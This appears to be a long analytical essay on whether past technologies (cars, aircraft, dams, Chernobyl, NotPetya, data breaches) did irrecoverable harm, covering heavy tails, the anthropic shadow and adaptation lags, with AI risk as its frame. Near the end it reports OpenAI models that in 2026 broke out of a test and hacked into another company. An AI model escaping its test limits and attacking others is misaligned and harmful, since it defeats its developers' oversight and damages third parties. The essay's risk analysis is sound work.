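Many cities were rebuilt around the car in the twentieth century, and their layout has outlasted the people who chose it. Once homes, shops and offices are far apart, each bus route serves too few people to run often, so residents buy cars and then vote for more roads. Nearly all vehicles can be replaced within a few decades, but the streets and property lines remain.

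Some cities have nevertheless reversed part of this. Seoul demolished an elevated expressway in its centre and reopened the stream underneath in 2005. Utrecht, in the Netherlands, turned part of its medieval canal into a motorway in the 1970s and restored the canal in 2020. Such projects are expensive, and they are easier in a dense old centre than in a suburb of houses on large plots. Still, both cities undid the change within a lifetime, so a car-based layout is not irreversible in the sense used here.

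Removing a highway can't bring back the neighbourhood displaced by its construction. US transport officials estimate that building the interstate highways displaced more than a million people, many of them in poor and Black neighbourhoods.

### Did any harm become irrecoverable?

None of the four technologies has yet done irrecoverable harm to a whole society. When Climate Action Tracker warns of an "irrecoverable overshoot", it means that temperatures would not come back below 1.5°C, not that societies would lose the ability to act.

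That ability separates irrecoverable harm from damage that lasts for generations. How long a harm lasts is a poor guide to whether it is irrecoverable. Sulphur hexafluoride from today's switchgear will still be in the air in the year 3000, but it is unlikely to bring down any government. On the imaginary island that depended on a single grain crop, irrecoverable harm took only two winters.

Late action on carbon dioxide has remained possible and worthwhile, partly because warming grows roughly in proportion to total emissions. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. Five years of delay therefore does permanent damage, but governments, laboratories and power companies are still in place afterwards and can do better.

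Parts of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets may pass a point after which they keep shrinking even if temperatures stop rising. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had not studied warming of 3°C or more enough to rule out that it could cause societies to collapse. Under current policies, warming is projected to come close to 3°C, with a wide margin of error.

Whether a harm can be undone also depends on which society suffers it. Solomon and colleagues expected the sea to eventually cover many small islands, whatever people did after the emissions. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 11,000 people, lies mostly less than three metres above the sea. Under a treaty with Australia, up to 280 of its citizens can move there each year, and most of the population entered the first ballot in 2025. Tuvalu still has a government and is building up land to stay above the water. If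 that fails, Tuvalu will not recover from damage that larger countries can survive, even though it emitted almost none of the carbon dioxide.

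## When did a single event cause much of the harm?

Some harms happen in a day, while others take decades, such as the sea covering Tuvalu. One can measure how concentrated a harm is by dividing the deaths or losses in its largest event by the total over a long period.

Road crashes killed about 4.04 million Americans between 1899 and 2024. The deadliest crash happened in September 1963, when a freight train hit a makeshift bus outside Chualar, California, and killed 32 farm workers, according to Buffalo television station WGRZ. Those deaths were 0.0008% of the total. The deadliest airline accident killed 583 people in March 1977, when two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife. That was about 0.7% of the roughly 80,000 people killed in airline accidents since 1946.

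The share of harm caused by a single event depends on the period measured. In 2025 one Air India crash killed 241 of the 394 people who died aboard airliners, or 61%. Almost any rare harm looks concentrated over one year, so this share is informative only when the period contains many events.

### Heavy tails

The capacity of a bus or an airliner limits how bad one crash can be, but a stolen database might contain records on a hundred people or a billion. Losses from data theft can have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

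Suppose the chance of a loss above x falls as x to the power −α. If α is 2, losses above ten million are a hundredth as common as losses above one million but ten times as large, so they add only a tenth as much to the total. If α is 0.7, they are about a fifth as common, so they add twice as much. Losses above 100 million add twice as much again, so a few giant losses make up most of the total.

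*Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) sets out the exact result, which Bingham and Teugels proved in 1981. For α between 0 and 1, the expected ratio of the total to the largest loss tends to 1/(1 − α) as losses accumulate. At α = 0.7, the total averages about 3.3 times the largest loss, even after thousands of losses. When α is above 1, the average loss is finite, so the largest loss's share of the total shrinks towards zero.

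The figure of 0.7 comes from *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, in which Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly American, from 2000 to November 2008. For breaches of more than about 70,000 records, they estimated α at 0.7, give or take 0.1. They also pointed out that with such a tail, the total number of records breached grows more than proportionally with time, because a longer period has more chances to include a giant breach. Doubling the period multiplies the typical total by about 2.7. The internet can therefore seem to be getting more dangerous when the underlying risk hasn't changed. For the same reason, data from a short period will usually make a heavy-tailed danger look milder than it is.

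Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest disagreed in 2015. Breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over a decade, they found, according to Berkeley Lab, Hofmeyr's employer. They also found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, described the sizes well. Such a distribution still allows for occasional huge breaches, but its average is finite, so no single breach keeps making up much of the total as more occur.

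Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, combined two databases and found an even heavier tail, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. But they also found an upper limit of about 200 million records per breach, which they expected to rise by 50% in five years. Without a limit, and with α near 0.5, we would expect the largest breach to account for about half of all the records exposed. The largest breach then known, at the software company Adobe, exposed about 152 million of the 1.98 billion records in their data, or 8%.

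Then, in 2017, Yahoo revealed that hackers had stolen data on all three billion of its accounts in August 2013. The breach fell in the middle of the period that Wheatley and colleagues had studied, but they could not have known its full size. It was fifteen times their estimated maximum, and including it raises the largest event's share of the total from 8% to 60%. The worst event on record can therefore be a poor guide to how bad an event can be.

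### The September 2001 attacks

On 11 September 2001, al Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed 2,977 people, more than five times as many as died at Tenerife. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had previously killed fewer than 50 Americans, according to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report. About 98% of the Americans they had killed by the end of that day therefore died in that morning's attacks.

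Officials had judged the danger of terrorism by the size of a typical attack. A few months before the September 11 attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that "catastrophic" terrorism did not represent most of the attacks the country would face, or "most of the costs that terrorism imposes on U.S. interests". He was right that most attacks would be smaller, but badly wrong about where most of the harm would come from. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, was far more alarmed. Yet even he, when he urged a colleague on 4 September to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead rather than thousands.

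There had been precursors. In December 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an Air France jet. They probably planned to destroy it over Paris, though they may have meant to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos stormed the plane in Marseille. In early 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad told police in the Philippines that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters with Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Their main plan was to bomb twelve American airliners over the Pacific within two days.

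In August 1999, the FAA's intelligence office considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking but called it "an option of last resort", because it would give hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea. In 1998, Clarke ran an exercise in which a stolen jet full of explosives headed for Washington, and it ended without a clear solution.

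Hindsight makes these clues look plainer than they were. Clarke told the commission that agencies received tens of thousands of threat reports, probably more, and that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more theory among many. This is a fair defence of the analysts, but a weaker one of the government as a whole. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody had worked out how an attacker would use an airliner as a weapon, or watched for signs such as suspicious people learning to fly large jets. It also said that a serious study could have suggested changes such as stronger cockpit doors.

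### The locked door

After the September 11 attacks, the FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to fit reinforced cockpit doors. Nobody has since hijacked an airliner and flown it into a building. *Flight Deck Security* calls the armoured door extremely successful, but it isn't the only reason such attacks stopped, because people also began to resist hijackers. Airlines had taught crews to cooperate and wait for negotiations, but passengers on the fourth hijacked plane fought back that same morning after learning by telephone what had happened to the others.

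Cockpit doors that lock to keep out hijackers also allow one pilot to lock out the other. On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Euronews (2015) reported that Germanwings, unlike some other airlines, did not require a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit when a pilot stepped out.

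There were warnings this time too. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people. Lubitz had suffered severe depression in 2008–09. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that a doctor referred him to a psychiatric hospital for possible psychosis two weeks before the crash, and that several of his sick notes never reached the airline. On the flight to Barcelona on the morning of the crash, he repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet while alone in the cockpit. The plane was already in a normal descent, so its path didn't change, and French controllers' screens did not yet show the setting.

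Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation regulator advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, and it relaxed that advice the following year. The BEA's recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health and medical confidentiality, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*. The locked door still seems justified, since the attacks that led to it killed twenty times as many people, but it shows how a remedy for one concentrated harm can make another possible.

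### The bombing of cities

Aircraft have done far more concentrated harm in war. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, and the raids showed what larger fleets might do. In 1923 lawyers from six countries, meeting in The Hague, drafted rules that would have banned bombing to terrorise civilians and limited air attacks to military targets, but no government adopted them as binding law.

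People did heed the warning in other ways. Britain moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children, out of its cities in September 1939, and governments built shelters. But unlike air-crash investigators, who study disasters to prevent more of them, armed forces studied the early raids to make later ones deadlier. British planners learned from German attacks on British cities that fire destroyed more than explosives did, and in 1943 the US Army built copies of German and Japanese houses in the Utah desert to find out how best to burn them.

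On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers burned much of eastern Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people, probably more than have died in all airline accidents since then combined. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed around 140,000 by the end of the year, though some estimates are half that. In 1977, 54 years after lawyers had drafted rules for air warfare, a protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibited armed forces from treating a whole city as a single target. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

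### Vajont, Banqiao and Chernobyl

Large blackouts also cause much harm at once, but disasters at hydroelectric dams have killed more people in a single event. On 9 October 1963, about 260 million cubic metres of rock slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in northern Italy. The dam held, but a wave went over it and killed around 2,000 people, most of them in the town of Longarone.

The engineers knew that the mountain was moving. The geologist Edoardo Semenza, whose father had designed the dam, had identified a huge ancient landslide on the slope. In November 1960 a slide of 700,000 cubic metres fell into the lake, and a crack two kilometres long opened above it. In response, the company lowered the water, dug a bypass tunnel and commissioned a scale model, which suggested that even a fast slide would be safe if the lake stayed below 700 metres above sea level. The lake was at about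 that level that night, but the model was based on a much smaller slide than the one that came, and nobody had evacuated Longarone.

The Banqiao dam in central China collapsed on 8 August 1975, after a typhoon brought more than a metre of rain in three days. Dozens of other dams failed in the same flood. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to about 230,000, and the higher ones include deaths from the famine and disease that followed. The collapse may be the deadliest failure of any structure, but engineers elsewhere had little chance to learn from it because the government kept its official toll secret until 2005.

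China had many smaller dam failures to learn from. By later official counts, more than 500 of its dams, nearly all small, failed in 1973 alone. The hydrologist Chen Xing had warned in the 1950s against building so many reservoirs in the region. He wanted twelve sluice gates on one large dam, but officials cut the number to five.

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data calculated that hydropower has caused about 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour since 1965, a figure that includes 171,000 deaths from the Banqiao dam failure in China in August 1975. Without Banqiao the rate is only 0.04, so that one event accounts for about 97% of the deaths. Using the official toll of 26,000 instead, its share is still more than four fifths. Someone who reviewed hydropower's record in July 1975 would have concluded that it was very safe.

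But Banqiao also controlled floods and stored water for irrigation, and China would probably have built it without the turbines, so it is unclear how many of the deaths to blame on electricity. Banqiao's share would also be much smaller if we counted all the harm from generating electricity, because smoke from coal-fired power stations kills hundreds of thousands of people a year without any single disaster.

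At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the reactor's shutdown system helped cause the explosion of 26 April 1986. Operators normally push control rods into a reactor to slow the reaction. In this design, the rods had graphite tips that could briefly speed up the reaction if most of the rods were withdrawn, and operators had withdrawn most of them for a test that night. About 30 people died within a few months. The World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the accident, and estimates that cover the rest of Europe are several times higher.

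Engineers had measured this fault in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. The designers told other plants and proposed changes but did not carry them out, and Chernobyl's operators did not understand the danger. As with the DC-10's cargo door, people who could have ordered a repair knew about the fault early enough to have it fixed before the accident. After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type within a few years.

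### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The internet has had no disaster on this scale, but many copies of a program can fail at once. On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence sent malicious software, later called NotPetya, through the updates of a Ukrainian tax program. It scrambled computers' files beyond recovery and spread within hours to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The losses reported in all internet crime complaints to the FBI that year totaled $1.4 billion. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows how much a yearly count of complaints can miss.

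The WannaCry worm had used the same Windows flaw six weeks earlier, and many organisations had hurried to install Microsoft's patch. NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected machines, so it could spread to fully updated machines on the same network. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite worms as a danger that society overcame through resilience, including bug bounties, safer operating systems and better patching. They add that the transition was neither smooth nor painless. NotPetya supports their caveat, because it spread through a trusted update and careful patching did not stop it.

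Maersk recovered, with some luck. The attack had wiped out nearly all its copies of the database that controlled access to its network. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the machine that held it. The company used that copy to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

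This had happened before on a smaller scale. In April 2010 a faulty update from McAfee, another security company, crashed computers around the world. McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, George Kurtz, later founded CrowdStrike. The obvious precaution is to send an update to a few customers first. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of its software, but not for the frequent small updates that tell the software what to look for. After its own failure, it began releasing those in stages too.

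### Does the record depend on leaving out war?

For aviation, the largest event's share of deaths depends largely on whether deliberate attacks are counted. Adding deaths from the September 11 attacks to those from airline accidents raises that share from 0.7% to nearly 4%. Air raids in the Second World War killed at least a million people, so including them would multiply aviation's total more than tenfold, and Hiroshima alone would account for around a tenth of it.

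There is a reasonable case for leaving out people killed in air raids. Air forces killed them deliberately, and airworthiness inspections could not have prevented their deaths. The long record of making airliners safer is still good evidence about accidents. Armies have also destroyed cities without aircraft, so one cannot blame aircraft for every death in a raid.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations because the country that runs a careless power station suffers most of the harm. They think accidents with civilian AI would also mostly harm the country responsible. Chernobyl mostly supports their argument, since the Soviet Union suffered the worst of the harm, but fallout also reached much of Europe, and some Welsh farmers could not freely sell their sheep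 until 2012.

This argument justifies the exclusion when asking how well societies prevent accidents, but not when asking whether they have kept a technology from causing catastrophe, because warnings about AI include deliberate attacks. The boundary is also hard to draw. The September 11 hijackers used ordinary passenger jets. NotPetya was a military attack, but it spread through tax software, relied partly on a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and mostly damaged private companies.

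AI is already crossing that boundary. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude as they began operations in Iran, less than a day after the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk for restricting military use. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that armed forces lack the pressures that make civilian organisations careful. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians suffer the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy hides many of those mistakes. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Military exercises that use too little AI face a funding review, so a commander who waits for better evidence may lose money.

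## What can technologies we survived tell us about harms nobody recovers from?

No technology has ended civilisation. This is reassuring, but it is harder to interpret than a falling death rate, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) gives the textbook example, in which people who study returning aircraft see only the kinds of damage that let a plane fly home.

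### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this bias makes people underestimate the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. "Anthropic" refers to the conditions that observers need to exist. The shadow is the set of events that no observer could find in their own past, because those events would have prevented the observer from existing.

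Suppose that over some long period a planet has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of those. Life also remains on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have life, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from these planets' histories. The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues wrote that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

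The argument was mainly about natural hazards, but it seems to apply to inventions too. Anyone who looks back on past technologies lives in a world those technologies did not destroy, however dangerous they were.

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the argument leaves out half of the evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he agrees that survivors of a dangerous world will usually have seen unusually few disasters, but adds that a dangerous world is also unlikely to have survivors. We can see how the two effects combine by comparing a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is one in two per period, with a million mild ones, where it is one in eleven. On both kinds of planet, an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten.

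| | Dangerous planets | Mild planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

People on the surviving dangerous planets have been lucky. About 39% of those planets have had only one eruption, when five or six would be normal. But so few dangerous planets survive that a planet with one eruption in eleven periods is about 72 times as likely to be mild as dangerous. Its inhabitants can reasonably trust the eruption frequency in their records. Thomas compares the mistake of ignoring how rare surviving dangerous planets are to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

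Thomas answers the objection that people on the dead planets cannot do this calculation by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's history and faces no danger herself. Unlike us, she could have recorded the end of life on Earth. But she and we have the same facts about eruptions, and it would be strange to draw different conclusions from them merely because we live on different planets.

Survivorship bias does mislead people who choose their sample by looking for survivors. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. He learns little about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found ten centenarians whether or not the diet helped them. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have learned a great deal.

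The dispute affects real estimates. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated how often cosmic events destroy a planet like the Earth and everything near it. To avoid relying on our own survival, they used data on when planets formed, and concluded with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. By Thomas's method, survival alone supports a more reassuring minimum of about 4.5 billion years.

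Toby Crisford had already made a similar objection in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined observers whose sky changes colour depending on past catastrophes, and pointed out that once they have counted the catastrophes, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour.

The best attempt to defend the anthropic shadow comes from Lukas Finnveden, in the comments on Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which linked to the paper. Suppose you think the risk per period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and you then survive one period. Ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk to 35.7%. Some philosophers think you should also reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever exists. If there are two inhabited planets, that rule gives 38.5%, so survival is still evidence of lower risk, though slightly weaker. Survival would count for nothing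 only if you compared yourself solely with people at the same stage of history, and another commenter, Trammell, knew of nobody who had argued for such a rule.

The theory of such reasoning is still unsettled, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another basis for it. But Thomas seems right that survival counts as evidence. Humanity survived electricity and aircraft, which is some evidence that technologies of that kind rarely destroy the societies that use them, though there have been very few such technologies.

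### How much can a few cases show?

Four technologies in a row without irrecoverable harm are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each new technology has the same chance, p, of doing irrecoverable harm, independently of the others. The chance that all four do none is (1 − p)^4, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. This is a 95% upper bound on p, because at any higher risk, all four would avoid irrecoverable harm less than one time in twenty. A risk of 10% per technology would be alarming, yet all four would still avoid such harm about two times in three.

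The 53% is the highest risk that the four cases can't rule out, not an estimate of the risk. The formula uses only the number of cases, so it would give the same figure for four brands of pen that had never destroyed a society. We are sure that pens are safe because we know what a pen can do, and the formula doesn't take that knowledge into account.

Adding technologies that did no irrecoverable harm lowers the upper bound on the risk. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies. They include the wheel, the printing press and electricity, according to *Position* (2023), a critical review of claims about language models. If none of the 24 did irrecoverable harm, the upper bound is about 12%. Ruling out a risk of 1% in the same way would take about 300 technologies that did no such harm.

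The count of 24 is itself debatable. In his review of *Economic Transformations* (2006), Mokyr asks why the list includes ships but not the screw, which is part of almost every machine, and the wheel but not the ball-bearing. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey report in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that some scholars recognise only two or three general purpose technologies since the industrial revolution. With three, the limit would be 63%. Cars and aeroplanes qualify only under a broader definition, which includes a technology with one main use if most of the economy relies on it.

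The cases are not independent either. As Bekar and colleagues point out, electricity helped make the computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. Many of the same countries and institutions also dealt with the harms of all four. If the four count as only two independent cases, the limit rises to 78%.

The cases are also unfinished. Power stations and engines are still adding carbon dioxide to the air, so nobody can yet record their final effect. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only how long those patients have lived so far.

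The economists also chose their list from technologies that had already come into wide use, much as the researcher in Thomas's example picked people who were already a hundred. An invention that ruined the first society to adopt it, before anyone else took it up, would probably not be on the list.

Whether all 24 are harmless depends on whose society we consider. The three-masted sailing ship, which is on the list, carried European conquerors and diseases to the Americas, where whole peoples died out. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) mentions the annihilation of several Native American nations as an example of harm that was final for a people, though not for humanity. The ship was not the only cause, but if we count it as one failure in 24, the upper bound rises from 12% to about 18%.

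### Which technologies belong with AI?

Economists have good reasons to put AI in the same class as electricity. *AI and the Economy* (2026) defines a general-purpose technology as one that applies across many industries, keeps improving, and makes other innovations more valuable. AI meets all three criteria, which supports using the history of electricity to predict how AI will change factories and offices.

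The fact that AI and these earlier inventions are all general-purpose technologies is a poor reason to expect similar harms. Bekar and colleagues define such technologies by how they develop and combine with others, and deliberately leave out their effects on the wider economy. They count the laser, for instance, which spread to shops, hospitals and observatories without much disruption because it fitted into the existing economy. If membership of the class doesn't predict even economic upheaval, it can hardly predict how many people a technology might kill. The class also includes biotechnology, which can be used to engineer a virus, so belonging to it doesn't show that AI is safe.

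To predict harm, it makes more sense to group technologies by how they cause it. Nuclear weapons can destroy many cities within hours, and governments built them in large numbers because they feared their rivals. AI would belong in the same group if it gave a few states or companies comparable power and fear of rivals kept them from slowing down. One large difference is that a nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, while anyone with suitable computers can copy an AI program.

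In that respect AI may be closer to engineered pathogens, which also multiply and which a small group might release. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the result openly. AI would fit this class if harmful copies could spread faster than defenders could respond. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might also change its plans when defenders find a countermeasure.

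Synthetic chemicals such as CFCs and PCBs suggest a slower danger, in which damage builds up unnoticed while people use a product as intended. Flattering chatbots might do harm in this way. Chemicals also show how much the upper bound on the risk depends on which technologies we count. Industry has made many thousands of chemicals, and if we count 10,000 that did no irrecoverable harm, the bound falls to 0.03%. That figure is no more trustworthy than 53%, because most of those chemicals never reached the upper atmosphere or anyone's bloodstream. CFCs did spread worldwide, and they might have done far worse damage if manufacturers had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine.

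AI as a whole therefore doesn't fit any single class. A self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian belongs with cars, and road safety is a good guide to how a city might respond. But the history of cars offers little guidance on a system that helps someone design a pathogen, which belongs with biotechnology even if the same company made both systems.

### Dangers that allow no second attempt

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This is close to irrecoverable harm worldwide. He argues that people learned to manage car crashes, epidemics and earthquakes by trial and error, because these happened many times and survivors could improve the response. For an existential risk, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Governments would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it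 before it hurt anyone.

He gives two reasons to doubt that they would. Institutions developed to handle ordinary disasters may not take an unprecedented one seriously enough. Each country also has an incentive to leave the expense to others, as with carbon dioxide emissions. Foresight may not be enough either, since people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

The logic is sound for any danger that allows only one attempt, but we cannot use it to identify those dangers. Steve Fuller, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, argued that people are resilient enough to recover from the errors that come with the normal advance of science. He may be right, but past recoveries are weak evidence for this because they come from the same short list of cases.

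Knowing how something works can partly make up for a lack of past cases. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They had no earlier tests to count, so they worked from physics, calculating that burning nitrogen would lose heat faster than it produced it and the fire would go out. Even Ćirković and colleagues, who distrust the historical record more than most, accept this kind of evidence. They say astronomers can judge that a passing black hole is unlikely to destroy the Earth because astronomers know roughly how many such objects are nearby.

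Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, so the test at Bikini Atoll released about 15 megatons instead of the expected six. The reasoning about nitrogen was safer because it had a margin for error and rested on well-tested physics. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of how an AI system far more capable than people would behave, which is partly why researchers still disagree about whether the danger is speculative.

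Sceptics can also point out that every prediction of the end of civilisation has failed so far. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. According to Bostrom, the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that it would kill everyone.

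In one sense these failures were guaranteed, because nobody could have checked a correct prediction. But if Thomas is right, they are still evidence, especially against the people who were most certain. Decades without a nuclear war suggest that von Neumann was badly overconfident. They are weaker evidence against Kennedy, since an event with a one in three chance usually doesn't happen. They also don't show that the danger was imaginary, because fear of nuclear war led governments to take precautions, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

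Anyone who groups AI with catastrophic technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens also needs evidence. Those technologies have not done irrecoverable harm to humanity either, so grouping AI with them does not by itself show that AI is likely to. At most, it shows that waiting for a disaster would be a bad way to learn, and only if there is evidence that AI has the relevant features, as the mousepox experiment provided for engineered viruses. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked into another company are evidence that AI systems can act outside the limits their developers set. But OpenAI could still investigate and report the incident, so it is not evidence that people would be unable to recover.

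## How long did adaptation take, and will AI allow as much time?

Societies took 15 to 85 years to adapt to the six harms below, counting from the first recognised harm to the first measure that substantially reduced it. The last column shows a looser measure, the time from the event that finally moved people to act to their first organised response, which ranged from a few weeks to two years.

| Harm | Start | First measure that substantially reduced it | Adaptation lag | Trigger to first response |
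|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816, death count begins | 1852, second federal safety act | 36 years | *Moselle* explosion to 1838 act: under 3 months |
| Electrical fires | 1882, Edison's first New York station | 1897, National Electrical Code | 15 years | Chicago fair (1893) to testing laboratory (1894): 1 year |
| Road crashes | 1899, death count begins | 1984, first state seat-belt law | 85 years | Nader's book (1965) to 1966 acts: about 1 year |
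| Air collisions | 1922, first between airliners | 1958, Federal Aviation Act | 36 years | Grand Canyon collision (1956) to 1958 act: 2 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1926, sales resume | 1973, phase-out begins | 47 years | Factory deaths to city bans (1924): weeks |
| Internet worms | 1988, Morris worm | 2004, Windows firewall on by default | 16 years | Morris worm to response team: 5 weeks |

All the measures are American, though the 1922 collision happened over France. Two starting dates are substitutes. Electrical fires have no agreed first case, so that row starts when Edison began selling power in New York. The row for leaded petrol starts when its use became widespread, because doctors recognised the harm to the public so late. The end dates for wiring and airspace are based on engineering judgment, not on counts of fires or collisions before and after the measures.

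Other reasonable start and end dates change the figures a great deal. The road figure drops to 69 years if the count ends with the first federal car standards in 1968, and to 26 if it also starts with DeHaven's 1942 study of falls. The air figure nearly doubles, to 71 years, if the count ends when American airliners had to have collision-warning equipment, at the end of 1993. The figure for leaded petrol is 70 years if the count ends with the American ban of 1996, and 95 if it ends with the last sales in Algeria.

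The looser rule makes institutions look faster than they were, because it counts any action, whether or not it worked. The city bans on leaded petrol did not last, and the 1988 response team could not make anyone install a fix. The stricter rule can be unfair to institutions, because it counts years when the remedy would have made no sense. In 1899, for example, the United States had only a few thousand cars, and a seat-belt law would have been pointless. Neither rule shows institutions getting steadily faster, since the two shortest lags are about a century apart. Six cases, picked partly because they have usable dates, are too few for an average to mean much.

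### Two steamboat laws

Steamboats offer the best comparison of a law that failed with one that worked, because Congress legislated twice on the same danger. High-pressure boilers on the western rivers sometimes burst and killed dozens of people at once. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these state laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that summer.

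The 1838 steamboat act required federal judges to appoint inspectors but set no criteria for inspections. Boat owners paid the inspectors $5 an inspection, which was their only income from the job. The 1852 act put inspectors on the government's payroll and made them test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also capped the working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case and introduced licences for engineers and pilots.

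Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the effect of the 1838 and 1852 acts on explosions per million person-miles, allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. Over the eight years after the 1852 act, explosions averaged a little under 40% of the rate implied by the earlier trend. The gap was widest at first and had narrowed by 1860, which suggests that the law partly brought forward a decline already under way.

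The regulations may deserve less credit than that. Around 1850, many boats also got a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues think government-funded research on boilers may have saved more lives than the regulations did.

Their figures also show that boats were getting safer during the 36-year lag, long before an effective law. Explosions per person-mile fell by about four fifths between the late 1820s and the years just before the 1852 act. But passenger travel grew more than fortyfold, so deaths from explosions on those rivers rose from about 90 in 1825–29 to about 900 in 1848–52. With cars, too, the risk per mile later fell while the number of deaths rose.

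### Noticing a harm and acting on it

People noticed boiler explosions immediately but misunderstood them for 20 years. One popular theory was that water in the boiler turned into explosive gas. A federally funded team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this and other theories between 1831 and 1836, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. Few people on the rivers read the results until the government published long extracts in 1849. Of the 36-year lag, about 20 years were spent finding the cause and 16 acting on it.

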